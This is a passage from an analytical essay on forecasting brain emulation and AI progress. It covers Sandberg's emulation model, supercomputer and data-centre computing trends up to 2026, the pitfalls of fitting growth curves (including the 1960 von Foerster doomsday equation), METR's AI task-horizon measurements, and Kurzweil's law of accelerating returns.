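Only the computing date rests on a measured trend. Sandberg chose the times for scanning and neuroscience himself, and he says the model in many ways just combines his own guesses. He doubts that anyone can estimate the neuroscience time properly. Estimating it from how long similar scientific problems took to solve would require knowing which problems are similar, and nobody will know that until they understand this one much better. The model still helps show how the guesses interact, but its narrow range of 2053 to 2080 mostly reflects what Sandberg put in. That range isn't useful to a reader who thinks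 the neuroscience could take 200 years.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, objects to the S-shaped price curve in the earlier version. In that curve, the cost of computing falls to a permanent floor, which most runs approach by about 2040. If the floor is too high for an emulation, the model implies that emulation will never be affordable. Hanson finds it plausible that costs will fall more slowly, but not that they will soon stop falling permanently while computers are still far more expensive than brains. He also points out that the budget for an emulation never grows in the model, as if economic growth had stopped.

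The appendix to version 1.2 removes the floor, and the median moves from 2064 to 2115. Emulation arrives later, even though computing can keep getting cheaper, because the exponential curve follows the slower long-run trend and misses the speed-up after 2000, whereas the S-shaped curves follow the speed-up and then flatten. Sandberg therefore changed the pace of improvement as well as removing the floor, so the appendix is a poor test of Hanson's objection.

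A rough calculation isolates the floor's effect better. Suppose computing follows the same path as in the main results of version 1.2, but keeps getting cheaper where the curves would have flattened. The 20 per cent of runs that failed would eventually succeed, and no other run would be delayed. About half of all runs had already succeeded by 2072, so the new median could be no later than that. It might even be earlier than 2064, because some runs limited by computing would succeed sooner. Removing the floor would therefore raise the share of runs that succeed from 80 to 100 per cent and delay the median by at most eight years.

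Removing the floor has a larger effect with the Nordhaus data, which Hanson was criticising. More than half of those runs failed, so the share that succeed would roughly double. Many of the new successes would probably come late, and the median could move well beyond 2059. Hanson's objection is strong, but it affects whether emulation ever arrives in the model more than when it arrives.

A growing budget matters less while computing is still getting cheaper. A budget that grows by 3 per cent a year is about 4.4 times larger after 50 years, which brings the date forward by roughly four years on the slower trend. But once prices stop falling, a growing budget is the only way to buy more computing.

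The data are compatible with almost any floor, so the failure rate depends heavily on the choice of curve. In version 1.2, the 90 per cent range for the computing a dollar buys in 2100 runs from about 10⁹ to 10⁴⁶ million instructions per second.

### The computers of 2025 and 2026

Enough time has passed to check the roadmap's earliest dates. In November 2026, the fastest machine on TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, was China's LineShine, at about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. Five machines on the list exceeded 10¹⁸ FLOPS, the roadmap's processing demand for the spiking level. But growth was slower than the roadmap's faster trend, a tenfold increase every 3.7 years. If the top speed had grown at that rate from Roadrunner's level, the fastest machine in 2026 would be about 34 times faster than LineShine.

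The price of computing also fell more slowly than the faster trend predicted. The American supercomputer El Capitan, which reached the top of the list in 2024, runs at 1.809 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical cost of such a machine at $600 million. At that price, $1 million buys about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS, 300 times as much as in 2008. This is a tenfold improvement every 6.5 years before adjusting for inflation, which almost exactly matches the roadmap's slower trend. If it continues, $1 million will buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS in about 2040, rather than in 2019.

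The comparison changes if we include AI data centres, which usually don't appear in the supercomputer ranking. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the two largest sites together have the computing power of about 2.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the two sites could together perform about 2 × 10²¹. That is a fifth of the roadmap's requirement for electrophysiology, but only one five-thousandth of its requirement for the metabolome. The ranking, by contrast, measures actual performance on a test with 64-bit numbers. The data centres' figure is comparable with the roadmap's requirements only if an emulation can tolerate the lower precision.

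According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued, a single site would reach the metabolome level in the mid-2030s, about half a century before the roadmap's slower date. But by the roadmap's figures, computing has never become cheaper nearly that fast, so most of the growth must come from building larger sites. Spending and electricity use can't keep doubling every seven months for long.

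Zanichelli and colleagues also made new estimates of the computing an emulation would need, using a simple model of spiking neurons and a more detailed one that divides each neuron into five electrical compartments. With either model, a worm or fly brain would fit on a single modern graphics chip, a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster, and a human brain would need a very large one, though no larger than the biggest AI systems. The roadmap assumes thousands of compartments per neuron for electrophysiology, which helps explain why their estimate is lower. They warn that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Neither model includes the lasting changes in connections between neurons that would let an emulation form new memories.

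Memory has turned out to be a bigger problem than the roadmap suggested. Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to become affordable no later than processing power, so Sandberg left it out of his 2014 model. But from Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 to El Capitan, processing power grew about 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold. El Capitan exceeds the roadmap's processing requirement for the spiking level but has only about two-thirds of the required memory. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the speed of the links between chips are now the main hardware limits on emulating mammal brains.

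### What was missing

Small animals are the best test of whether computing has been the obstacle, because emulating their brains takes so little of it. Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that computers were already powerful enough to emulate a honey bee's brain. On their slower trend, $1 million would buy enough processing power to emulate a mouse's brain at the spiking level by about 2023. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues still describe validated emulations of the worm, the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly as goals for future work.

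For the worm and the fly, researchers already have wiring diagrams and enough computing power. They lack the measurements needed to turn a wiring diagram into a working model, such as how strongly each connection acts and how each cell responds to its inputs. Many different models often fit recordings of normal brain activity equally well, so researchers also need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes. In Sandberg's terms, neuroscience is the binding input for these animals. For humans, researchers also lack a complete wiring diagram, so scanning and neuroscience are both holding emulation back, and it is unclear which will take longer.

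Computing at the human scale has not been enough by itself to produce a human emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a simulation that used 14,000 graphics chips to approach the size of a human brain, but with simplified biology. Nobody has had the data to build an accurate spiking model of a person's brain, so the spiking level may still be detailed enough. But the lack of a human emulation does show that the roadmap's date for affordable computing was not a date for emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom called their dates the earliest possible, but they also expected computing power and funding for scanning to be the most likely obstacles, and they were wrong about computing power for small animals.

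Which obstacle is overcome last affects how much warning people would get. If it were computing, researchers would probably emulate smaller animals first and then wait for computers powerful enough to emulate a human. If it were neuroscience, Sandberg notes that a breakthrough could come suddenly, after years without apparent progress. Computers might by then be powerful enough to run many emulations at once. In the runs of his model where scanning or neuroscience came last, $1 million of computing could run at least several billion emulations in a quarter of cases and at least 10¹⁶ in a tenth. Sandberg is unsure how plausible such extremes are.

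## Can a growth curve show when the growth will slow?

Sandberg's median date for emulation moved by half a century when he replaced his S-shaped price curves with an exponential, even though he fitted both to past computing prices. In extrapolation, several growth equations often fit the same history about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### Three growth equations

Suppose N is the size of something at time t, such as a population or the amount of computing a dollar buys. Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth differ in how the percentage growth rate depends on N.

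| Curve | Growth rate | Size at time t | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | r | N₀e^(rt) | Fixed at 0.69/r |
| Logistic | r(1 − N/K) | K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | Lengthens as N nears K |
| Hyperbolic | aN^(1/k) | C / (t₀ − t)^k | Shrinks to nothing at t₀ |

A logistic curve starts out almost exponential, but its percentage growth rate falls from the beginning as N approaches the ceiling K. The curve reaches half of K at its midpoint, m, which is also its inflection point. N grows by more each year until m, then by less each year. By m, the percentage growth rate is already half its original value.

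In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as N rises, so the doubling time shrinks and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, t₀. No population or computer can become infinite, so a hyperbolic equation must fail before t₀, though it may fit the data very well until it fails.

### The ceiling problem

Long before the midpoint, a logistic curve is almost identical to the exponential curve Ke^(r(t − m)). Dividing the logistic by that exponential gives 1/(1 + e^(r(t − m))), which equals 1 − N/K. So a quantity at 5 per cent of its ceiling is 5 per cent below the exponential, and one at 20 per cent of its ceiling is 20 per cent below.

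A gap of 5 per cent is easy to miss if the measurements are uncertain by about as much. Fitting an exponential to the data makes the gap smaller still, because the best fit will have a slightly lower growth rate. Yet when the gap reaches 5 per cent, the midpoint is only about 4.2 doubling times away at the original rate, or eight and a half years for something that doubles every two years.

Even if a forecaster knows that growth has a ceiling, early data are a poor guide to its height. Two logistic curves can have the same early growth even if one has a ceiling ten times as high as the other. When the lower curve has reached 5 per cent of its ceiling, the two differ by only 4.5 per cent, but the higher curve will reach its midpoint 3.3 doubling times after the lower curve reaches its own.

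Small measurement errors can greatly change an estimated ceiling. Suppose the true ceiling is 1,000, and somebody measures the quantity three times, one early doubling time apart, at 12.35, 24.39 and 47.62. Three measurements are just enough to solve for a logistic curve, and these give a ceiling of about 1,000. If the last measurement is 5 per cent too low, the estimated ceiling falls to about 190. If it is 5 per cent too high, no ceiling fits, because the growth rate seems to be rising. Even rounding the three figures to one decimal place changes the estimate to about 1,350.

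If the measurements instead come from around the midpoint, at 333, 500 and 667, the same errors of 5 per cent give ceilings of about 790 and 1,500. That range is still wide, but it is usable. The ceiling can be measured only after growth has slowed a good deal, when a forecast of the slowdown is much less useful.

More measurements help if their errors are independent, but they don't remove the uncertainty about when growth will slow. Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to many data points, and his 90 per cent range for how much computing a dollar would buy in 2100 still spanned 37 powers of ten. The limit can also change when engineers replace one technology with another, and even perfect measurements of the old technology won't show the limit of the new one.

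### The population equation of 1960

A famous extrapolation of world population shows how long a wrong equation can keep matching the data. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began with the logistic curve, which fit the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. In that curve, the growth rate falls as numbers rise, because crowded organisms compete. But humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming hazards. Von Foerster and colleagues therefore let the growth rate rise with population, which gives hyperbolic growth.

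They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the constants that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The typical error was about 7 per cent. Because the exponent is close to 1, a population twice as large grows at nearly twice the percentage rate.

The formula reaches infinity in mid-November 2026, and the paper's full title named the day as Friday 13 November. The exact day was not a serious prediction, since the fit had a margin of plus or minus five and a half years and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called the choice of day a joke in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), which Newsweek published on that date.

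The paper's general formula for the doubling time is (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × (t₀ − t). With k = 0.99, this is 0.503 times the years left until t₀, so each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. A scanned copy of the paper shows 0.445 instead of 0.503, which must be a misprint or a scanning error. The table compares the population predicted by the paper's growth formula with rounded United Nations estimates, both in billions.

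| Year | Formula | Actual | Doubling time in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 34 years |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 26 years |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 14 years |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 3.5 years |
| 2024 | 63 | 8.2 | 1.4 years |

The formula predicted population well for about 35 years. The historian Alan MacEachern writes in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) that its projections beat those of most demographers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and that the actual population began to fall below them around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts the population still above the projection in 1994. The actual and projected figures were nearly equal in those years, so a small revision to the population estimates is enough to change the date when the population fell below the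 projection.

### Why it worked and why it stopped

The formula beat demographers' forecasts partly because those forecasts were poor. Conventional projections repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the economist Javier Birchenall, whose 2026 essay on the equation is the subject of Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026). Medicine, sanitation and better food production had lowered death rates in much of the world while birth rates stayed high. An equation with accelerating growth therefore came closer to the actual population than one with steady or slowing growth.

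But the formula's accuracy was also partly luck. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that world population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963. The formula gives about 1.6 per cent for that year, and by 1975 the population was about 13 per cent larger than the formula predicted. Between 1975 and 2000, population grew by about 1.7 per cent a year, while the formula gives 2.6 per cent. The early lead therefore disappeared, but only in the 1990s, and until then the formula's totals looked good although its account of growth was already wrong. The equation assumes that the growth rate rises as population rises, but after 1963 the rate fell while population kept rising.

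People who checked only the totals could easily have missed this. Stuart Umpleby lists two later articles in the journal Science, which had published the original paper. They are "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). By 1987 the growth rate had been below its peak for 24 years.

The growth rate is therefore a better warning sign than the total, but it is harder to measure. If two population counts taken ten years apart are each wrong by 1 per cent, in opposite directions, the estimated annual growth rate will be wrong by about 0.2 percentage points, which is enough to hide a fall from 2.2 to 2.0 per cent. A real fall may also be temporary. In 1970, nobody could have known from the figures alone that the growth rate would never return to its 1963 peak.

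The change was mostly that people had fewer children. Contraception became easier to get, more women had an education and paid work, and more families lived in cities. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended a cut of about half, but there is little reason to think their article caused the decline.

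An ordinary logistic curve would have come closer to the recent totals, but perhaps for the wrong reason. The usual argument for a ceiling is that a growing population runs short of food or space, but neither shortage caused growth to stop accelerating after 1963. The United Nations also expects population to decline slightly after peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and a logistic curve cannot show that decline. According to Bradshaw (2026), researchers still poorly understand how the size of the world population makes further growth easier or limits it. The demographer Peter McDonald, cited in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), says that fertility is difficult to predict more than about ten years ahead.

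### What the error margin left out

The equation has clearly failed, although its margin of five and a half years either way runs from 2021 to 2032 and has not yet ended. About 8.3 billion people were alive in October 2026 (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). Even with t₀ moved to the late end of the margin and the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 22 billion people for 2024. The margin covered uncertainty about the constants but not the chance that population would stop following the equation.

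As another reason for confidence, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used their equation and the population figures of his time to predict doomsday to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the error was supposedly about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond the last observation.

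Those shrinking errors are less reassuring than they seem, because they measure how well earlier fits would have agreed with the 1960 fit, and there was no actual doomsday date to compare them with. The extrapolation was short only as a share of the calendar, at 4 per cent of the time since the year 0. It was enormous in terms of growth, because the population had to go from under 3 billion to infinity. The equation also gives an absurd result when extended backwards, putting the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, as von Foerster and colleagues pointed out.

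Other equations fit population history too. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online tutorial, lets readers adjust the constants and suggests trying a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17, which also gives a reasonably good fit. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit to growth, which gives a reasonable fit with no doomsday. These are fits by eye to data that include years after 1960, so they don't show what someone could have concluded in 1960. Still, they show that a good fit to past data is only weak evidence for a particular doomsday date, or for any doomsday.

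Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook the demography of his own period for a permanent feature of the world. He writes that an observer in 200 BCE would have made the same mistake by extrapolating from the growth that followed the invention of farming, and would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000.

It is unclear how far von Foerster and colleagues meant their date as a forecast. The paper's subtitle makes it conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to argue for population control. Rocha (2026) reads the paper the same way in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. MacEachern (2026), who went through von Foerster's archive for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, is less sure that anyone can fully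 recover his intentions. Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never said in print that he didn't mean the date seriously. He defended the mathematics against critics and then never wrote about population again. If the paper was a warning, the lack of a doomsday doesn't mean it failed. But textbooks often took the equation at face value, and read that way it was a forecast that failed.

### The length of tasks AI systems can complete

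Many specialists in Caviola and Saad's survey tied their dates for digital minds to AGI, so their forecasts depend on how long AI abilities keep growing at the present pace. METR's measurements of task length have led to a dispute over whether that pace will continue. METR fits an exponential curve to them, while *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that curves which level off are just as plausible.

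METR's method has two steps. It first gives each AI model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how often the model succeeds. In the original study there were 170 tasks, and METR measured the length of each by the time a human expert takes. It then fits the equation

p = σ(β(log h − log L)), where σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x).

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task of length L, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When L equals h, the chance is 50 per cent, so h is the model's "50 per cent time horizon". The function σ is S-shaped, but at this step it describes how one model's chance of success changes with task length, not growth over time.

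In the second step, METR plots the logarithm of h against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in h. In the original study, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in log h. The exponential curve fitted substantially better than the linear and hyperbolic curves METR also tried.

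Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve (which they call a sigmoid) to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had considered such a curve and put its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. Their curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

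That comparison favours the logistic curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They chose their curve to minimise errors in h, while METR minimised errors in log h, and the scores of 27 and 340 measure errors in h. A curve that is 10 per cent too low misses a two-minute horizon by 0.2 minutes and a 160-minute horizon by 16 minutes. The two errors count equally in logarithms, but when they are measured in minutes and squared, the second counts 6,400 times as much. The most recent few models therefore almost entirely determine the shape of the logistic curve.

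The logistic curve would have an advantage even if both sides measured errors in the same way. With a high enough ceiling, it is practically an exponential over the range of the data, so the best logistic fit can never be worse than the best exponential fit, whether or not there is a real ceiling. A better test is to compare how well each curve predicts data from models released after the fit.

### Growth from several technologies

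Ge and colleagues also give a reason to expect a slowdown. They divide a model's ability into a base component and a reasoning component, which comes from training the model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview introduced this training to the public in September 2024. Each component follows its own logistic curve, and reasoning multiplies what the base model can do. In their fit, the base component passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning component was projected to pass its own in June 2026.

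They prove a more general result about products of logistic curves. Suppose overall ability is the product of k technologies with evenly spaced midpoints. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Before the first midpoint, all k technologies grow exponentially, so the product grows at k times the rate of one. As each technology levels off, the combined rate drops by the rate of one technology, until the last midpoint passes and growth stops.

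In this model, growth stays exponential only if developers keep finding new technologies. A forecaster who extends METR's line is therefore implicitly predicting more breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning. That prediction has some support, since AI has had several such breakthroughs in the past decade, but the data on existing models can't confirm it. Ge and colleagues leave the question of whether more will come to people who know the field. They also concede that their division into two components is crude and that multiplying the components is an assumption.

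Ge and colleagues' evidence for this combined model is also weak. Its average squared error was 204, lower than METR's 340, but it has more adjustable constants. When they replaced the two logistic curves with exponentials, the error rose to 2,875. Yet that version can come arbitrarily close to METR's simple exponential if its reasoning component is made very small, so it should have been able to score about 340. It probably did worse because they fitted it to the AI models' success rates on individual tasks and then scored it on horizons. The high error is therefore weak evidence about whether growth is exponential.

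### What later measurements showed

New measurements soon cast doubt on the simple logistic curve, whose inflection point is at half its ceiling. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection point, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, gave it a horizon of 214 minutes. The curve's ceiling should therefore be no more than about twice that, or roughly seven hours. But in May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The comparison is not exact because Ge and colleagues used results from the older set of tasks, but the change of tasks is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

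Ge and colleagues said they weren't trying to produce a rigorous forecast, so it would be unfair to call this a failed prediction. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and METR's original trend did not hold up either. From GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, one doubling in seven months gives about seven hours for March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview. The actual figure was more than twice as high. *Time Horizon 1.1* had already put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

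This acceleration is consistent with the general idea behind the combined model, in which a new technology such as reasoning would add its growth rate to that of the base models. It is also consistent with a faster exponential or, over so short a period, with hyperbolic growth. But the version that Ge and colleagues fitted stays close to METR's original curve until about 3 July 2026, so it was probably too low in the spring as well. Unlike the other curves, it predicts that horizons will level off after that date.

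METR's current tasks are badly suited to testing this claim. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To estimate a model's 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. If a model can do nearly everything in the set, the estimate depends on a handful of the hardest tasks or on extending the fitted curve past them. If measured horizons flattened above 16 hours, AI progress might have slowed, or the tasks might have become too easy. METR would need many longer tasks to find out which.

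## Is there a law of accelerating technological progress?

According to Ge and colleagues, growth built on several technologies stays exponential only while new technologies keep arriving. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks they will keep arriving at an increasing rate. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) presents this acceleration as a regularity in every evolutionary process, from the first cells to computers.

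### What the law claims

In Kurzweil's account, each method of computing follows an S-curve and levels off as it reaches its limits. By then a new method is ready to take over, so computing as a whole keeps improving. He counts five methods since the US census of 1890: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

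Progress also feeds on itself, because engineers use today's computers to design better ones. Kurzweil writes this loop as two equations. If V is the computing power a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, then

V = C₁W and W = C₂∫V dt.

Together they make W grow in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds a second loop. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, so he multiplies V in the second equation by N, a level of spending that itself grows exponentially. Now the growth rate rises exponentially too, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. (The solution printed in the essay has an exponent proportional to t², which is slower than that. Solving the equations correctly does give a double exponential.)

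To test this, he plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the 20th century. His fitted curve for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year y is

10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11).

The doubling time in this formula is about three years in 1925, 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2050.

Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity as 10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 buys that capacity in about 2023 and the capacity of 10 billion brains in about 2049. He says that changing the estimate by orders of magnitude would move the dates by only a few years, which is true if growth really accelerates. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom put the demand of a metabolome-level emulation at 10²⁵ FLOPS, which $1 million buys in 2039 on Kurzweil's formula but not until 2087 on their slower price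 trend.

### From computing to minds

Kurzweil calls adequate hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He expects the software to come mainly from studying the brain. Researchers would first scan thin slices of frozen brains, and by about 2030 they would send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of living ones. He also expects scanning to improve exponentially, as sequencing did during the human genome project. Critics had said that sequencing the genome would take thousands of years at the initial speed, but the project finished slightly ahead of its 15-year schedule.

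*The Law of Accelerating Returns* describes two uses for a brain scan. Engineers could work out how each region processes information and build something similar, or they could copy a particular person's brain in full. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, reports two predictions he has since repeated. He expects that in 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that the Singularity will come in 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

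In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil compares the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is difficult to see. He doesn't mean that some quantity becomes infinite, although the name suggests it. His formula is a double exponential, which is finite at every date, unlike the 1960 population equation. The year 2045 marks a level of progress that he considers transformative, not a special point in the formula, and someone with a different threshold could read another year off the same curve.

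He also does not claim that the law settles whether these machines will be conscious, so at most it gives a date for machines that might be digital minds.

### Does more computing bring understanding?

In October 2011, Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that a singularity might happen one day, but not by 2045. They said that running existing software on faster hardware would not be enough, and that writing much smarter software would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, which had barely begun. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes both sides at length.

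AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* divides Allen and Greaves's case into three possible sources for the software: a detailed understanding of the brain, a duplicate of a brain, or an equivalent built from scratch. They considered all three unlikely by 2045, mainly because of what they called the complexity brake: the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Duplicating a brain runs into the same problem, because a scan shows the parts but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that Allen and Greaves compared this to simulating a bird's flight, where a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough without knowing how everything works together.

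In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his later book. He mainly replied that the brain's design can't be as complicated as they suggested, because the genome has to contain it. He estimated that the genome holds tens of millions of bytes of design information for the brain. That is too little to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections separately, so he argued that most of the wiring must repeat the same patterns.

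This does limit how long a description of the newborn brain's design needs to be, given a cell that can read the genome. It doesn't show that the description is easy to find or understand, since a short set of rules can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them. The argument is also of little help for emulation, because a copy of a particular person needs everything that person has learned, which Kurzweil himself estimates at thousands of trillions of bytes.

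Lincoln Cannon (2011) replied differently in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. For a brain, that works only if they understand the parts. Kurzweil told Allen that he wasn't proposing to simulate a whole brain without understanding how it processes information.

AI Impacts objects that Allen and Greaves gave no measures of progress. Even if brain science is slow and has far to go, it might still succeed by 2045. Later evidence supports one part of their case better than another. Researchers have the worm's wiring diagram but still no validated emulation, as the bird comparison would lead one to expect. But Allen and Greaves also doubted that AI built from scratch would improve quickly, and the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, has grown at least exponentially since 2019. Developers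 achieved this largely by training bigger networks on more data, with little help from neuroscience. Kurzweil had pointed out in his reply that much of AI had progressed without insight into the brain. The complexity brake is therefore a stronger argument against early dates for emulation than against early dates for capable AI.

### Will the next technology arrive on time?

Kurzweil's law also requires each new computing technology to be ready when the old one levels off. Suppose each technology lasts 20 years and improves computing a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, so that the average doubling time is two years. If one successor arrives ten years late, that thousandfold improvement takes 30 years, and everything after it on the curve comes a decade late. For growth to accelerate, successors must arrive sooner each time or bring bigger improvements.

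Allen and Greaves objected that the law only describes past rates of progress, so it could stop holding at any point. Kurzweil answered with the laws of thermodynamics, under which a gas as a whole behaves very predictably even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. Likewise, he argued, computing as a whole follows a smooth path even though nobody can predict which research project will succeed. He added that when engineers could see the end of vacuum tubes coming, the pressure to find a replacement grew.

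The comparison with a gas is weak for handovers from one technology to the next, which the law depends on most. A gas is predictable because it contains an enormous number of molecules, whereas Kurzweil's history of computing contains only four handovers. Pressure to find a successor explains why people look for one, but not why a good one should exist or be ready in time. There was pressure in aviation too, but airliners still cruise at about the speed of the jets of the late 1950s, and nothing replaced Concorde after it retired in 2003. Kurzweil could reply that he finds the smoothest trends in information technology. But people chose computing as an example after it had already grown for a century, so its record probably makes successful handovers look more reliable than they are.

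Recent computing prices don't show the acceleration in his formula. The formula implies that the computing a dollar buys increased 74,000-fold between the supercomputers Roadrunner in 2008 and El Capitan in 2024, but it actually increased about 300-fold. A steady exponential describes supercomputers better than a double exponential. AI chips that work with less precise numbers have improved faster, so the shortfall is smaller for AI.

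Kurzweil also relies on lists of historical milestones. He says the steps from cells to humans took billions and then millions of years, early tools took tens of thousands, and the web took less than ten. The physicist Theodore Modis found a different pattern in similar evidence. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he combined milestone lists from a range of sources. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, so a shorter gap means a larger jump in complexity. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve and preferred the logistic, on which the pace of change had already peaked and would decline.

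The dates on such lists depend heavily on who chooses the events. Suppose a historian keeps one event for each halving of the distance to the present, from 8,000 years ago to 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000. The gaps between events will shrink as they approach the historian's own lifetime, whatever the events are. A historian who used the same rule in the year 1000 would have found change accelerating towards that year. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil answered the charge that he had chosen convenient events by plotting 15 lists from different sources, which showed the same acceleration. That rules out a personal bias, but all 15 lists could share a bias towards recent events if people remember those in more detail. Modis's alternative has the same weakness, because it starts from similar lists. It also has the odd implication, which he acknowledged, that we are about halfway through the lifetime of the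 universe.

The data on computers are much better. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil dismisses the idea that any calculating device from 1901 had better price-performance than those of 2001. Choosing different machines could not reverse this improvement, though it could affect whether the growth looks exponential or faster.

### The rising cost of each doubling

Even the steady exponential has taken growing effort to maintain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured this effort by dividing the semiconductor industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by about 7 per cent a year. The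 paper found declines in other fields too, including crop yields and medicine.

Kurzweil's equations have no term for problems getting harder. If we read his N as research effort, the growth rate should be proportional to it. 18 times as many researchers should then have made chips improve 18 times as fast, but they only kept the pace about the same.

But the problems got harder much more slowly than chips improved. Over about 43 years, chip density doubled some 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. Each doubling of density therefore took roughly 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. An industry can sustain that for decades by hiring, but not forever if the researchers have to be human, especially if world population peaks this century. If computers could do the research, cheaper computing would supply more researchers, and Kurzweil's feedback loop might work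 after all.

### Can progress feed on itself?

The singularity hypothesis is that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) argues that it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. The published version breaks such claims into three parts: a quantity (here the general intelligence of AI systems), its accelerating growth, and a resulting discontinuity in human history.

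Thorstad treats the existence of a law of accelerating technological progress as an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and gives reasons to doubt it. Good ideas become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues showed. One slow step can hold up a whole process, physical limits constrain chips, and large increases in computing have brought much smaller gains in intelligence.

The last reason matters most for an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the equation

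dI/dt = D/R,

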